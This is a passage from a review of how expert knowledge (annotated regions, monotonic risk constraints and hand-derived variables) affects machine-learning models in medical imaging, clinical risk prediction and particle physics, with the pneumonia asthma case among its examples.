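Faruqui and Dubey merge all the boxes on an image. Merging is safest when experts tend to leave things out, as people highlighting text often do, but it also keeps every mistake. In *MAGI*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ways of combining the regions that several annotators marked on CT scans. The table gives accuracy in percent.

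| Treatment of the regions | Lung nodules | Pancreatic tumours |
|---|---|---|
| No regions | 66.4 | 85.1 |
| One annotator at random for each image | 66.8 | 86.4 |
| Average mismatch over all annotators | 67.1 | 88.9 |
| Areas at least half of them marked | 67.4 | 88.8 |
| Learned annotators (MAGI) | 69.0 | 90.0 |

MAGI learns a profile of each annotator, such as a habit of drawing wide or narrow outlines. It uses the profiles to work out who drew which region and to fill in regions that an annotator never drew. It also learns how much weight to give each annotator.

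All of these methods did better than training without regions, by 0.4 to 5 points. But there were only 100 training images for the nodules and 40 for the tumours. The researchers had also created much of the disagreement by adding random errors along the outlines, which averaging removes well. Averaging would help less if two radiologists disagreed about which shadow is the tumour.

MAGI's weights have a further weakness. The model chooses them to minimise

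Σᵤ wᵤ × (distance between annotator u's region and the model's heatmap),

where the weights add up to 1. The sum is smallest when all the weight goes to whoever agrees best with the heatmap. That person may be the most careful annotator, but if the model is using a shortcut, it could equally be the one whose mistakes happen to cover it.

### Training on the wrong regions

If guidance works by showing the model where the evidence is, guiding it to the wrong regions should not help. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this on models that answer questions about photographs. Such models often guess from the question alone. If most training questions about the colour of a banana have the answer "yellow", a model can answer them without looking at the photograph. One standard test set therefore changes how often each answer occurs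 relative to training, so that these guesses fail.

HINT, which rewards a network for relying on relevant areas, had improved results on this test. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the human importance scores reversed, so that HINT rewarded attention to irrelevant areas, and then with random scores. They also tried a penalty that uses no areas and pushes the model's scores for all answers towards zero. The table gives accuracy in percent on this test, where the frequency of each answer differs from training, and on a second dataset, where it stays the same.

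| Training | Answers change | Answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human regions | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random regions | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| Penalty without regions | 48.9 | 62.6 |

Guiding the model toward irrelevant or random regions helped as much as guiding it toward human-chosen ones when the answers changed. A second guidance method gave the same result. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss simply keeps the model from fitting the training data so closely, which weakens the link it learned between questions and answers. HINT lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0% to 73.9%. Weakening the link helps when the link changes but hurts when it doesn't, as the last column shows.

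HINT did rely on relevant areas more often when trained with the human regions than with the wrong ones. But the area it relied on most was among the three most relevant for only 30% of its correct answers.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues ran a similar control in *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs*. They trained models with and without experts' regions to detect lung nodules, fluid around the lungs, or pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) in chest X-rays, then tested them on images from other collections. The experts' regions generally improved performance, but performance fell when the researchers used new random regions in every round of training instead. The content of the regions therefore seems to matter in this case. But the control was harsh, because the regions changed every round, while a mistaken expert would at least be consistent.

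The researchers were mainly interested in fairness, so they measured the gaps in performance between men and women and between younger and older patients. They report that guidance improved 27 of 30 comparisons, but that total seems to include six measurements of where the model looked. Their table lists 24 gaps between groups, of which 18 shrank and 6 grew. All eight gaps shrank for pulmonary oedema. For nodules, where the test set contained only 247 images, four shrank and four grew. Using regions for up to 75% of the data narrowed the gaps, but using regions for all of the data widened the gaps again.

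Guiding the model toward random regions also narrowed the gaps between men and women, so the experts' knowledge alone cannot explain the fairer results. Luo and colleagues suggest that random guidance weakens the link between the model's predictions and patients' sex. A simpler possibility is that a model that has become worse for everyone has less room to differ between groups.

Poor guidance can also lower accuracy. *From Attribution to Action*, by Hong, Chen and colleagues, trained classifiers on eight sets of ordinary photographs. When outlines from a general-purpose segmentation program guided the heatmaps, accuracy fell on six sets, by up to 2.9 points. The program often outlined the surroundings instead of the object. Using the brightness of each pixel as guidance, which should be close to meaningless, raised accuracy on four sets and lowered it on four. The paper describes both kinds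 of guidance as helpful, but its own table does not support that.

Their solution is a second network that learns to draw the masks. It looks for areas that are enough on their own for the classifier to recognise the object, and without which the classifier fails. This raised accuracy on six of the eight sets. But a network trained this way on images of collapsed lungs might well mark the chest drain, because the drain also lets a classifier recognise the diagnosis.

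### Hiding parts of the image

*Mask of Truth* tested what networks rely on by blacking out parts of images. The researchers trained networks on 93,203 chest X-rays to detect five conditions, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For all five conditions, networks trained on whole X-rays did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible.

Hiding only the lungs leaves their outline visible, so the researchers also hid the whole rectangle around them. Networks trained on those images still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 on every condition. A radiology resident who read images with the lungs hidden by either method identified only 2 of 35 conditions, including an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

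The networks had evidently found signals that the resident could not see, but most of those signals seemed to be specific to the collection they were trained on. On X-rays from elsewhere, networks trained on images with the lungs masked out scored between 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on whole images. The test used whole X-rays, which put the networks trained on masked images at a disadvantage. Networks trained only on precisely cut-out lungs did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60, so restricting a model to the right organ was not enough to make it work on X-rays from other sources.

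The researchers' test on glaucoma, an eye disease, shows that a model can use the wrong feature of the right region. Doctors look at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare its size with that of the hollow in its centre. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Networks did best when they saw only the disc, with an AUROC of 0.78. The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area in the images with glaucoma and left the healthy images unchanged. The AUROC rose to 1.0, so the networks treated a larger visible area as a sign of disease.

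The enlarged area also showed a thin rim of tissue that the networks had never seen in training, which may have contributed to the jump. If disc size explains the jump, though, the experts' region would not have helped, because it contains the misleading feature. Clinicians too seem more likely to mistake large healthy discs for diseased ones and small diseased discs for healthy ones.

### Editing the image

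Hiding an organ changes many features at once. A model's reliance on one feature is easier to measure by changing only that feature. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that comes close to this. It takes a real chest X-ray and a written instruction, such as to add a lung mass, and produces an edited version that otherwise resembles the same patient. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six findings the researchers kept, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases.

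The researchers used a tool to add one finding at a time to X-rays from healthy-looking patients, then ran existing diagnostic models on the results. In all the models, predictions also rose for findings the researchers had not asked the tool to add. When the tool added a lung mass, even the least affected model, Ark+, moved patients up by 20 to 58 percentile points for every other finding.

Some of these predictions may have been correct, because many of the images edited to show another finding also showed an enlarged heart. The share was 35% to 50% for most findings and 92% for oedema. The test is more convincing for pairs of findings where the editing tool produced one without the other.

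Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on both real and edited X-rays. On new images from the same hospital data, its AUROC for oedema was 0.901, compared with 0.766 for a similar model trained only on the real images. On PadChest, a collection from elsewhere, the AUROCs for oedema were 0.796 and 0.762, and the new model did better on five of six findings but slightly worse on lung masses. Part of this gain may come from the image generator inside the tool, which had been trained on another large collection of X-rays.

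The edited images also taught the model a new shortcut. Each edit added only one finding, so the model learned to treat one finding as evidence against the others and tended to underestimate a second when a first was present. Real patients often have several findings at once, so the shortcut could lead to missed diagnoses.

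## Constraining the direction of risk: pneumonia and prostate cancer

Clinicians can often say whether a factor should raise or lower a patient's risk, even when they cannot say by how much. Older patients are more likely to die of pneumonia, and a more advanced tumour makes long survival less likely. Rules like these suit the tables of ages, blood tests and diagnoses that hospitals already keep.

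A monotonic constraint builds such a rule into a model. If a factor is supposed to increase risk, raising it while every other feature stays the same must never lower the predicted risk. The reverse holds for a protective factor.

Suppose 10 of 100 patients with early tumours die, 16 of 100 with intermediate tumours and 12 of 100 with late tumours. An unconstrained model can fit these rates exactly, so it predicts a lower risk for late tumours than for intermediate ones. If predicted risk may never decrease as the stage advances, the best fit is 10%, 14% and 14%. The constraint averages the two groups that are out of order, which removes the reversal but does not make the predicted risk higher for late tumours than for intermediate ones.

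This is a hard constraint, unlike the expected signs in KnoBo, which only penalized a wrong sign. It does not fit every factor. Very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous in pneumonia, so a curve that can only rise would be wrong for temperature.

### One curve per factor

Reversals are easy to find in a generalized additive model, which gives each factor its own curve and adds up their values:

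log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted such a model to the records of pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. A factor that adds 1 point raises the risk to 23%, and one that subtracts 1 point lowers it to about 4%.

The model had 46 features and ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. It reached an AUROC of 0.858 on 4,352 test patients, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Making the model readable therefore did not reduce its accuracy on this task.

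A clinician can delete or redraw a curve. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the average score. The curves also reveal oddities in the records. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0 and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever compiled the data entered every normal heart rate as 0.

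Clinicians' categories lost some information. For an earlier study, medical experts had divided age and the other continuous measurements into ranges they considered meaningful. When Caruana and colleagues used those ranges instead of the raw measurements, the AUROC fell by about 0.01.

A monotonic constraint on age would have removed a dip in risk above the age of 100, which the researchers think is an accident of having so few patients that old. But if it applied to everyone, it could also have suppressed a pattern among patients with cancer. The term for age and cancer together added the most risk for the youngest of them, perhaps because they had cancers dating from childhood.

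### The asthma rule

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the project's aim as finding patients who could safely be treated outside hospital. The models predicted death, as Cooper and colleagues (1997) also state in their comparison of methods from the project. The models were meant to help decide whether a patient needed hospital care, but they did not predict that need.

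One method produced explicit rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues explain why this was dangerous. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Doctors usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care.
2. That care was so effective that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.
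3. A model trained on the records therefore learns that asthma goes with a low risk.
4. A hospital using the model would treat low-risk patients at home.
5. At home, patients with asthma would not get the care that had kept their death rate low.
6. The model would therefore underestimate the risk for patients with asthma whom it sent home.

The weakest steps are 1 and 2. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for them, and none of the 46 features records what treatment a patient received, so nobody could check the explanation with those data. But the conclusion needs only the weaker premise that patients with asthma would do much worse at home than their recorded death rate suggests.

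The project's neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression (0.86 against 0.77 on one dataset), but the team decided not to use them on patients. Although they knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, they worried that a neural network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

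Two decades later, the additive model learned the same asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. If an investigation confirmed this, they would delete or redraw the corresponding curves.

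### Risk under usual care and risk at home

The asthma pattern is true of patients who receive the care that doctors usually give them. It is false, or at least unsupported, for patients who do not. Some invented death rates make the difference clear:

| Patients | Under usual care | If sent home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 30% |
| Without asthma | 11% | 13% |

A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma is accurate on the records. But if the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, deaths among these patients rise from 5 to 30 in every 100. A clinician who changes the prediction to 30% prevents this increase, but the model then overestimates the risk by 25 percentage points for patients with asthma who still go to intensive care. The correction changes what the model predicts from the death rate under usual care to the death rate if these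 patients were sent home.

("At home" does not mean without any treatment. In the plan that Caruana (2017) describes in a talk, low-risk patients would receive antibiotics and call if they did not feel better.)

The correction is therefore right for deciding whom to admit, but wrong for estimating the prognosis of a patient already in intensive care or for judging a hospital by comparing its actual deaths with the number the model predicts. If the model predicts that 30% of patients with asthma will die, a hospital that treats many of them will seem to be saving lives when it is only providing the usual care.

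The right size for the correction is also hard to determine. If almost no patients with asthma went home, the records contain little evidence about what would have happened to them there. A monotonic constraint does not solve this, because the weight that best fits the data is negative and the constraint only raises it to zero. The model then treats patients with asthma like patients without it whose other features are the same. To give asthma a positive weight, a clinician has to redraw the curve by hand and choose its height.

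Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model can be a less effective repair than deleting the asthma curve. Caruana and colleagues note that removing a feature can change the curves of the remaining features. The curve for wheezing, for example, might absorb part of the asthma effect.

Even after a well-chosen correction for asthma, the other curves still show risk under usual care. If doctors treat patients with a very high fever more aggressively, the temperature curve will understate how dangerous such a fever would be at home. But the curve still rises, so a clinician checking only its direction would find nothing to correct. That check reveals a treatment effect only when the effect is large enough to reverse the curve.

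### Stage and survival in prostate cancer

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied reversals that probably had a different cause. They used records of 85,432 American men who had surgery or radiation for prostate cancer diagnosed in 2004 or 2005. Their models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. About 75% of the patients were.

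The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature should affect survival if everything else stayed the same. After discussing the majority answers with a clinical colleague, they settled on nine features for which an increase should only lower the chance of survival. These were age, other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood, and two scores for how abnormal the cancer cells look.

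To see how their model used a feature, the researchers set that feature to the same value for every test patient, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each possible value. The main model, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Although they trained it on 68,345 patients, the survival it predicted sometimes rose with tumour stage, PSA level or cell score. Some of these reversals occurred at values that many patients had, so rare values were not the only cause. In another example, an XGBoost model and a neural network trained on the same data both contradicted the clinicians about tumour stage, but their curves had different shapes.

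Models can disagree like this without differing in accuracy because features overlap. Suppose that two measures of stage, A and B, are equal in nearly every patient, and that the true risk score is A + B. The scores 2A and 3A − B then give almost the same predictions as A + B. But under 3A − B, a higher B lowers the predicted risk. This reversal appears only when B changes while A stays fixed, and almost no patient has such values. A monotonic constraint rules out 3A − B with almost no loss of accuracy, because it only chooses between models that predict about equally well, as in the cases D'Amour and colleagues describe.

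Vallon and colleagues retrained their model with monotonic constraints on the nine features. The AUROC was 0.77 with and without them. They then compared the two versions on smaller training sets, drawing 300 random sets of each size. The constraints improved accuracy when the training set had 100 or 200 patients, but made no visible difference in larger sets of up to 8,000.

The researchers also reversed all nine constraints, so that a higher stage or age could only improve predicted survival. This made the model significantly worse at every training size, which shows that it could not satisfy just any constraint without loss. The original constraints were harmless because the data support the clinicians' general directions.

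Equal accuracy does not prove that every reversal was false, because an average over 17,087 test patients could hide a real reversal in a small group. All the test patients also came from the same database as the training patients. The constrained model may work better in another country or decade, but the study did not test that.

### Whether clinicians notice

Vallon and colleagues next tested whether clinicians could tell the constrained model from the unconstrained one. They showed six clinicians a pair of bar charts for each of 216 patients. Each chart listed the five features that most influenced one model's prediction, as measured by SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from individual features. The clinicians chose the chart that seemed to show the better prediction.

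The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (confidence interval 41% to 54%), which is no better than chance. They were equally confident whichever model they chose. The researchers instead emphasise that clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two models' explanations differed more. Each additional unit of difference multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.34 (p = 0.031). This is weak evidence that clinicians can recognise the better model, especially since the experiment used pairs of models that differed more than most.

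The charts may be the cause, because a chart for one patient shows how much his tumour stage contributed to the prediction, but not what the model would predict if his stage were higher. A clinician cannot see a reversal in such a chart, but could easily see one in the curves of an additive model.

Experts reacted much more clearly when they could read the whole model. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) used a program that learns rules to screen patients for early dementia. Its inputs were each patient's age, sex, education and answers to standard memory questions. One learned rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and did not know the date or the name of a nearby street.

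The researchers attribute such rules to two causes. A later condition in a rule applies only to the patients who met the earlier ones, and in a small group an accidental pattern can look informative. Several conditions may also be about equally informative, and nothing in the program favors the one that makes medical sense. The researchers therefore excluded any condition whose direction contradicted medical knowledge, and asked two neurologists to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow the resulting rules.

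| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions in the wrong direction, per set of rules | 2.13 | 0 |
| Rating by a neurologist on the project | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Rating by an independent neurologist | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Accuracy fell to 88.1% when the researchers reversed the constraints, much as in the prostate study. Both neurologists preferred the constrained rules, and their ratings correlated more closely with the number of wrong directions than with the length of the rules. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001) was a follow-up with a second medical dataset. Experts were again more willing on average to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the unconstrained ones.

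Still, 2.38 out of 10 is a low score, and one of the constrained rules suggests why. It classified anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, regardless of how they did on the memory questions. The rule satisfies the constraint because the constraint checks only the direction of each condition, and more education does point towards "normal". But a doctor following the rule would miss every highly educated patient with dementia.

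Experts' willingness to use a model is also a poor test of whether it is right, because a model that repeats their mistakes should be just as acceptable to them.

### Constraints taken from the data

A constraint can specify a probability as well as a direction. Shahbazian, Trubitsyna and Mirtaheri (2025), in *Joint explainable and fair AI in healthcare*, trained a neural network on 768 diabetes records and penalised it when its predictions for patients with a measurement in a given range did not match a stated probability. For example, the network should predict a high probability of diabetes for patients with a glucose level above 170, because 84% of them have it.

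They write each constraint as a function gᵢ that is positive when the model violates it, and minimise

error + Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ + (μ/2) Σᵢ max(0, gᵢ)².

Each λᵢ starts at 0 and increases by μ × max(0, gᵢ) after every round of training. With μ = 1, the penalty for a violation of 0.2 is 0.02 in the first round, 0.06 in the second and 0.10 in the third. The penalty keeps growing until the model satisfies the constraint, so nobody has to choose its strength in advance.

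With all the constraints, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.6%. This is a gain of six patients, from 115 correct answers out of 154 to 121.

This gain probably did not come from expert knowledge. Shahbazian and colleagues say they drew on experts as well as the data, but their list of constraints gives the probabilities as empirical frequencies for each range. Such constraints mostly repeat what the data already contain. If derived from the pneumonia records, they would have specified a low risk for patients with asthma.

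The paper also treats an increase in a feature's SHAP value as a sign that the model agrees better with medical knowledge. With all the constraints applied, the importance of skin thickness and insulin more than doubled, while that of body mass index fell by 10%. The model's reliance on these features changed, but a larger contribution is not necessarily more accurate.

### Telling an error from a discovery

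When a model's risk curve runs opposite to what a clinician expects, the clinician may be right or the curve may reflect a real pattern. Retraining the model is an easy first check. If the reversal appears in some versions but not in others that are equally accurate, the data don't show which direction is right, and the clinician's rule is a sensible way to choose. Caruana and colleagues trained their model on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much each curve varied. They suggest a similar check on new data for an unexplained jump in risk at age 86.

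The asthma pattern would pass this test. A rule learner, logistic regression and an additive model all found it, so it was almost certainly in the records. But neither their agreement nor a drop in test accuracy after removing the pattern would show whether it comes from the disease or from the treatment.

Researchers can separate those two explanations by comparing patients who received similar care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* made roughly this comparison in critically ill patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Those with stable asthma had a 35% lower rate of death over 28 days than those without asthma, after adjustment for other differences. Access to intensive care cannot easily explain this, though doctors may admit less severely ill patients to intensive care if they have asthma.

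Patients having an acute asthma attack showed the opposite pattern, with about four times the odds of dying in intensive care. A feature that records only whether a patient has a history of asthma combines these two groups, and neither a positive nor a negative weight would be right for both.

Studies of other lung infections have also had conflicting results. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found 22% lower odds of death among those with asthma. In *Outcomes and risk factors with COVID-19 or influenza in hospitalized asthma patients*, patients with asthma went to intensive care more often but died less often than other patients, which is what Caruana and colleagues say happened with pneumonia. But *Asthma, from mild to severe, is an independent prognostic factor* found that COVID-19 patients with asthma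 had almost five times the odds of needing a ventilator, even after adjustment. None of these studies reproduces the pneumonia project, but they make it less obvious that the asthma rule was purely a product of better care.

A randomised trial would give a clearer answer, but doctors could not ethically send patients with asthma home at random. Until better evidence exists, the choice depends on how much harm each mistake could do. Admitting a patient who would have recovered at home wastes a bed and carries some risk, while sending home a patient who needed intensive care may be fatal. This is a good reason to correct the asthma curve for admission decisions, even though the pattern may be partly real.

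The argument is weaker where neither mistake is so serious, since surprising signals sometimes prove to be real. Pazzani and colleagues recognised that their program could never learn a condition in the wrong direction, however strong the evidence. They planned a softer version that would allow such a condition when none in the right direction was informative enough, and they suggested that trying to explain violations could lead to new insights.

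## Predictive features missing from experts' lists: particle collisions and tumour tissue

Testing whether experts have overlooked a signal is easier in particle physics than in medicine, because a computer can simulate millions of collisions with known labels. The Large Hadron Collider produces about 100 billion collisions an hour, of which only about 300 yield a Higgs boson, so physicists need classifiers to pick out the interesting ones. They traditionally gave these classifiers variables they had derived by hand from the detector's measurements. Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, tested how much those variables help and how much they leave out.

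In the main task, some collisions produced hypothetical heavy Higgs bosons and others produced pairs of top quarks. Both kinds end in the same visible particles, so a classifier has to rely on the particles' energies and directions. The raw data were 21 measurements per collision, mostly of momentum. Physicists used these to derive seven more variables, all invariant masses.

### The invariant mass

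If a particle decays into two others, B and C, physicists can recover its mass m from their energies E and momenta p:

m² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|²

Suppose a Higgs boson at rest, with a mass of 125 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), decays into two bottom quarks. Each quark carries 62.5 GeV, and they fly off in opposite directions. Their momenta cancel, so the formula gives 125 GeV. If the boson were moving, the quarks would have different energies and directions, but the formula would still give 125 GeV.

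Suppose two bottom quarks with the same energies come from unrelated sources and fly off at right angles. Ignoring the quarks' small masses, their combined momentum is 88.4, and the formula gives √(125² − 88.4²), or about 88. A result near 125 is therefore evidence of a Higgs boson. A physicist knows the formula from the theory of relativity, but a network that receives only the raw measurements has to learn something equivalent from examples.

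### Shallow and deep networks

The table compares boosted decision trees (the family that includes XGBoost), a shallow network with one hidden layer and a deep network with five layers. The significance is the expected strength of a discovery, in standard deviations, from 100 interesting collisions among about 1,000 others. Physicists usually require 5 standard deviations before announcing a discovery.

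| Model | Raw measurements | Derived variables | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |
| **Significance** | | | |
| Shallow network | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Deep network | 4.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Adding the physicists' variables to the raw measurements raised the shallow network's AUROC from 0.733 to 0.816. The low score on the raw measurements was partly due to the network having only 300 hidden units. With 1,000 units, a shallow network scored 0.788 on the raw measurements, slightly better than the 0.783 it scored on the physicists' variables alone. But having both still raised its score to 0.841, and increasing the number of units to 10,000 brought no further gain.

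Adding the derived variables to the raw measurements raised the deep network's score by only 0.005, while replacing the raw measurements with them lowered it from 0.880 to 0.800. The derived variables are calculated from the raw measurements, so they can make information easier to use but cannot add much. They can also lose information, and evidently did here. Extra layers made little difference to a network given only the derived variables (0.791 with three layers and 0.799 with six), so the network's design was probably not what limited its score.

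Baldi and colleagues also looked at which collisions each network selected. A shallow network given the derived variables mostly selected collisions with masses close to those expected for the new particles. The deep network selected these too, along with many collisions with other masses, probably because it had learned additional ways to rule out top quarks.

Limiting the deep network to the experts' variables, as a hard constraint would, therefore harmed its performance, while adding those variables as extra inputs did not.

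The gap was much smaller in a second task on hypothetical supersymmetric particles. Some of the particles in this task escape the detector, so physicists cannot reconstruct the masses and have worked hard to devise substitutes. A deep network scored 0.876 with the raw measurements, 0.869 with the substitutes and 0.879 with both. Even the shallow network did slightly better with the raw measurements than with the substitutes (0.867 against 0.863).

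### Translating a network into physicists' variables

By 2020, deep networks using low-level data had outperformed physicists' variables on several other tasks, such as identifying the type of quark behind a jet, a narrow spray of particles. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) investigated what such a network had learned.

The study compared neural networks at distinguishing jets from fast-moving W bosons from jets left by single quarks or gluons. A W boson can decay into two quarks, which leave a jet with two dense cores, whereas a single quark or gluon usually leaves a jet with one. A network given each jet as an image of 32 by 32 pixels had an AUROC of 0.9531. A network given six established variables, including the jet's mass, scored 0.9504. The difference is tiny but nine times its margin of error.

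To find the missing information, the researchers compared the two networks' decisions on pairs of jets, each consisting of one W jet and one ordinary jet. The networks disagree about a pair if one gives the W jet the higher score and the other gives it to the ordinary jet. This happened in about 3% of pairs. The researchers then searched 7,545 formulas for the one that most often ordered those disputed pairs as the image network did. The best formula agreed with the image network on 62% of them, where chance would give 50%:

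Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad)

Here z_a is the share of the jet's momentum that landed in pixel a, θ_ab is the angular distance between pixels a and b, and the sum runs over every choice of four pixels. If any two of a, b and c lie in the same direction, the angle between them is zero and so is the product. A jet with two perfectly narrow cores would therefore score zero. Squaring the shares gives more weight to the most energetic particles.

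With this formula as a seventh variable, the AUROC rose to 0.9528, which matches the image network within the margin of error.

Physicists neglected formulas like this one because they often prefer variables that stay the same when a particle splits into two that travel in the same direction. Theory can predict such variables more reliably. If a particle with a share of 0.4 splits into two with shares of 0.2, a plain sum of shares stays the same, but a sum of squares falls from 0.16 to 0.08. When Faucett and colleagues considered only formulas that such splits leave unchanged, the best one raised the score to just 0.9507. At least in the simulated data, a sensible theoretical preference had led physicists to overlook a useful formula.

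Still, the formula probably does not capture what the image network had learned. The two networks disagreed about roughly 3% of pairs even after the seventh variable had closed the gap in accuracy. A much simpler variable, the number of particles in the jet, did almost as well in its place (0.9525), and physicists had long used that number to tell quark jets from gluon jets. Faucett and colleagues suggest that one variable describes W jets better and the other describes ordinary jets better, and that both improve accuracy by about the same amount.

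The image network was nevertheless useful in the search for formulas. Starting from only a jet's mass and momentum, and using the network's decisions to search, the researchers needed seven formulas to match its accuracy. When they searched using the correct labels instead, the score never rose above 0.951. Even the best possible classifier gets some pairs wrong, and a search based on labels wastes effort on those pairs.

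Faucett and colleagues recommend training a deep network to find out how accurate a classifier can be, then translating the network into variables that physicists understand. One reason is that a network may rely on a quirk of the simulator. If physicists know which variable is responsible, they can study and calibrate it separately. The number of particles, for example, is sensitive to the detector's behaviour.

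### Connective tissue around breast tumours

Pathologists cannot simulate millions of tumours, but they can compare old tissue samples with what later happened to the patients. GEN's *Image analysis system predicts breast cancer survival* notes that current grading methods for invasive breast cancer use the same three features: how well the cancer cells form tubules, how abnormal their nuclei look and how often they divide.

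In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (2011), Beck, Sangoi and colleagues used software to measure 6,642 features of the cancer cells and of the stroma, the connective tissue around them. A model built on these measurements predicted survival among 248 patients in the Netherlands and 328 in Vancouver, and its score added information beyond the clinical, pathological and molecular factors that doctors already used. Three features of the stroma were more strongly associated with survival than the features of the cancer cells.

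People had defined all these measurements but had not decided in advance which ones mattered. Experts can therefore overlook predictive features even when those features are easy to describe.

The choice of which stromal property to measure also matters. *Reactive Stroma as a Transversal Prognostic Biomarker for Metastasis in Breast Cancer* (2026) includes an analysis of the total amount of stroma in 182 patients. Those with less stroma died sooner, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for factors such as age and tumour size.

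### Cancer cells beside fat

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on tissue slides from 2,439 patients in Graz, Austria, 912 of whom had died of their cancer. They did not give the network a list of features. As with the knee-pain network, the label came from the patients rather than from an expert's grade.

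Nine factors that doctors already record, including the tumour's grade and depth, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's risk score. To explain the rest, the researchers used a second network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance. The amounts of each group in a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation.

One group of patches showed small clumps of abnormal cancer cells next to fat. Its average risk score was 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest of the ten groups that best explained the score. The researchers called it the tumour-adipose feature. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death from the cancer within five years, using either the network's score or only the amount of this feature.

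| Patients | Network | Pattern alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stage II, 1984–2007 | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Stage II, 2008–2013 | 0.663 | 0.634 |
| Stage III, 1984–2007 | 0.655 | 0.629 |
| Stage III, 2008–2013 | 0.655 | 0.682 |

The pattern alone predicted survival nearly as well as the network, and in one group it did better. It also predicted survival among patients whose tumours were in the same depth category, so it does not just reflect the depth category that pathologists already record. Depth was a possible explanation because there is fat beyond the muscular wall of the bowel, and cancer cells beside that fat may mean that the tumour has grown deep.

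Sorting the patches also suggested that the network might be using blur as a shortcut. One of the ten groups that best explained the score consisted of out-of-focus areas, which the network associated with low risk. These areas mostly showed less aggressive tumour, so the network may have relied on the tissue rather than the blur. Describing the group lets a pathologist notice this possible problem.

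### Teaching the pattern to pathologists

Wulczyn and colleagues showed five people 200 patches and asked which ones contained the pattern. Two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and three non-pathologists scored between 90.0% and 95.5%. The pattern is evidently easy to see once someone has pointed it out.

Recognising the pattern in a small patch is easier than judging how much of it a whole tumour contains. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested the harder task on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. After studying examples, two pathologists examined the original glass slides and rated the pattern as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread. They gave the same rating in 72% of cases, and in 90% they agreed on whether the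 pattern was widespread. The kappa for that second judgement was 0.69, which compares well with published figures for some features that pathologists routinely assess.

The researchers had planned to count the pattern as present if it appeared in several places or was widespread. By that definition, after adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the pattern died at 1.55 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). There were only 36 deaths from the cancer itself, and the ratio for these was 1.86, which was not statistically significant (0.95 to 3.62).

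The finding held at a second hospital, but only for patients in whom the pattern was widespread. Compared with patients without the pattern, they had 1.87 times the overall death rate and 2.29 times the rate of death from the cancer, and both results were statistically significant. Patients with the pattern in only one or a few places did no worse than those without it.

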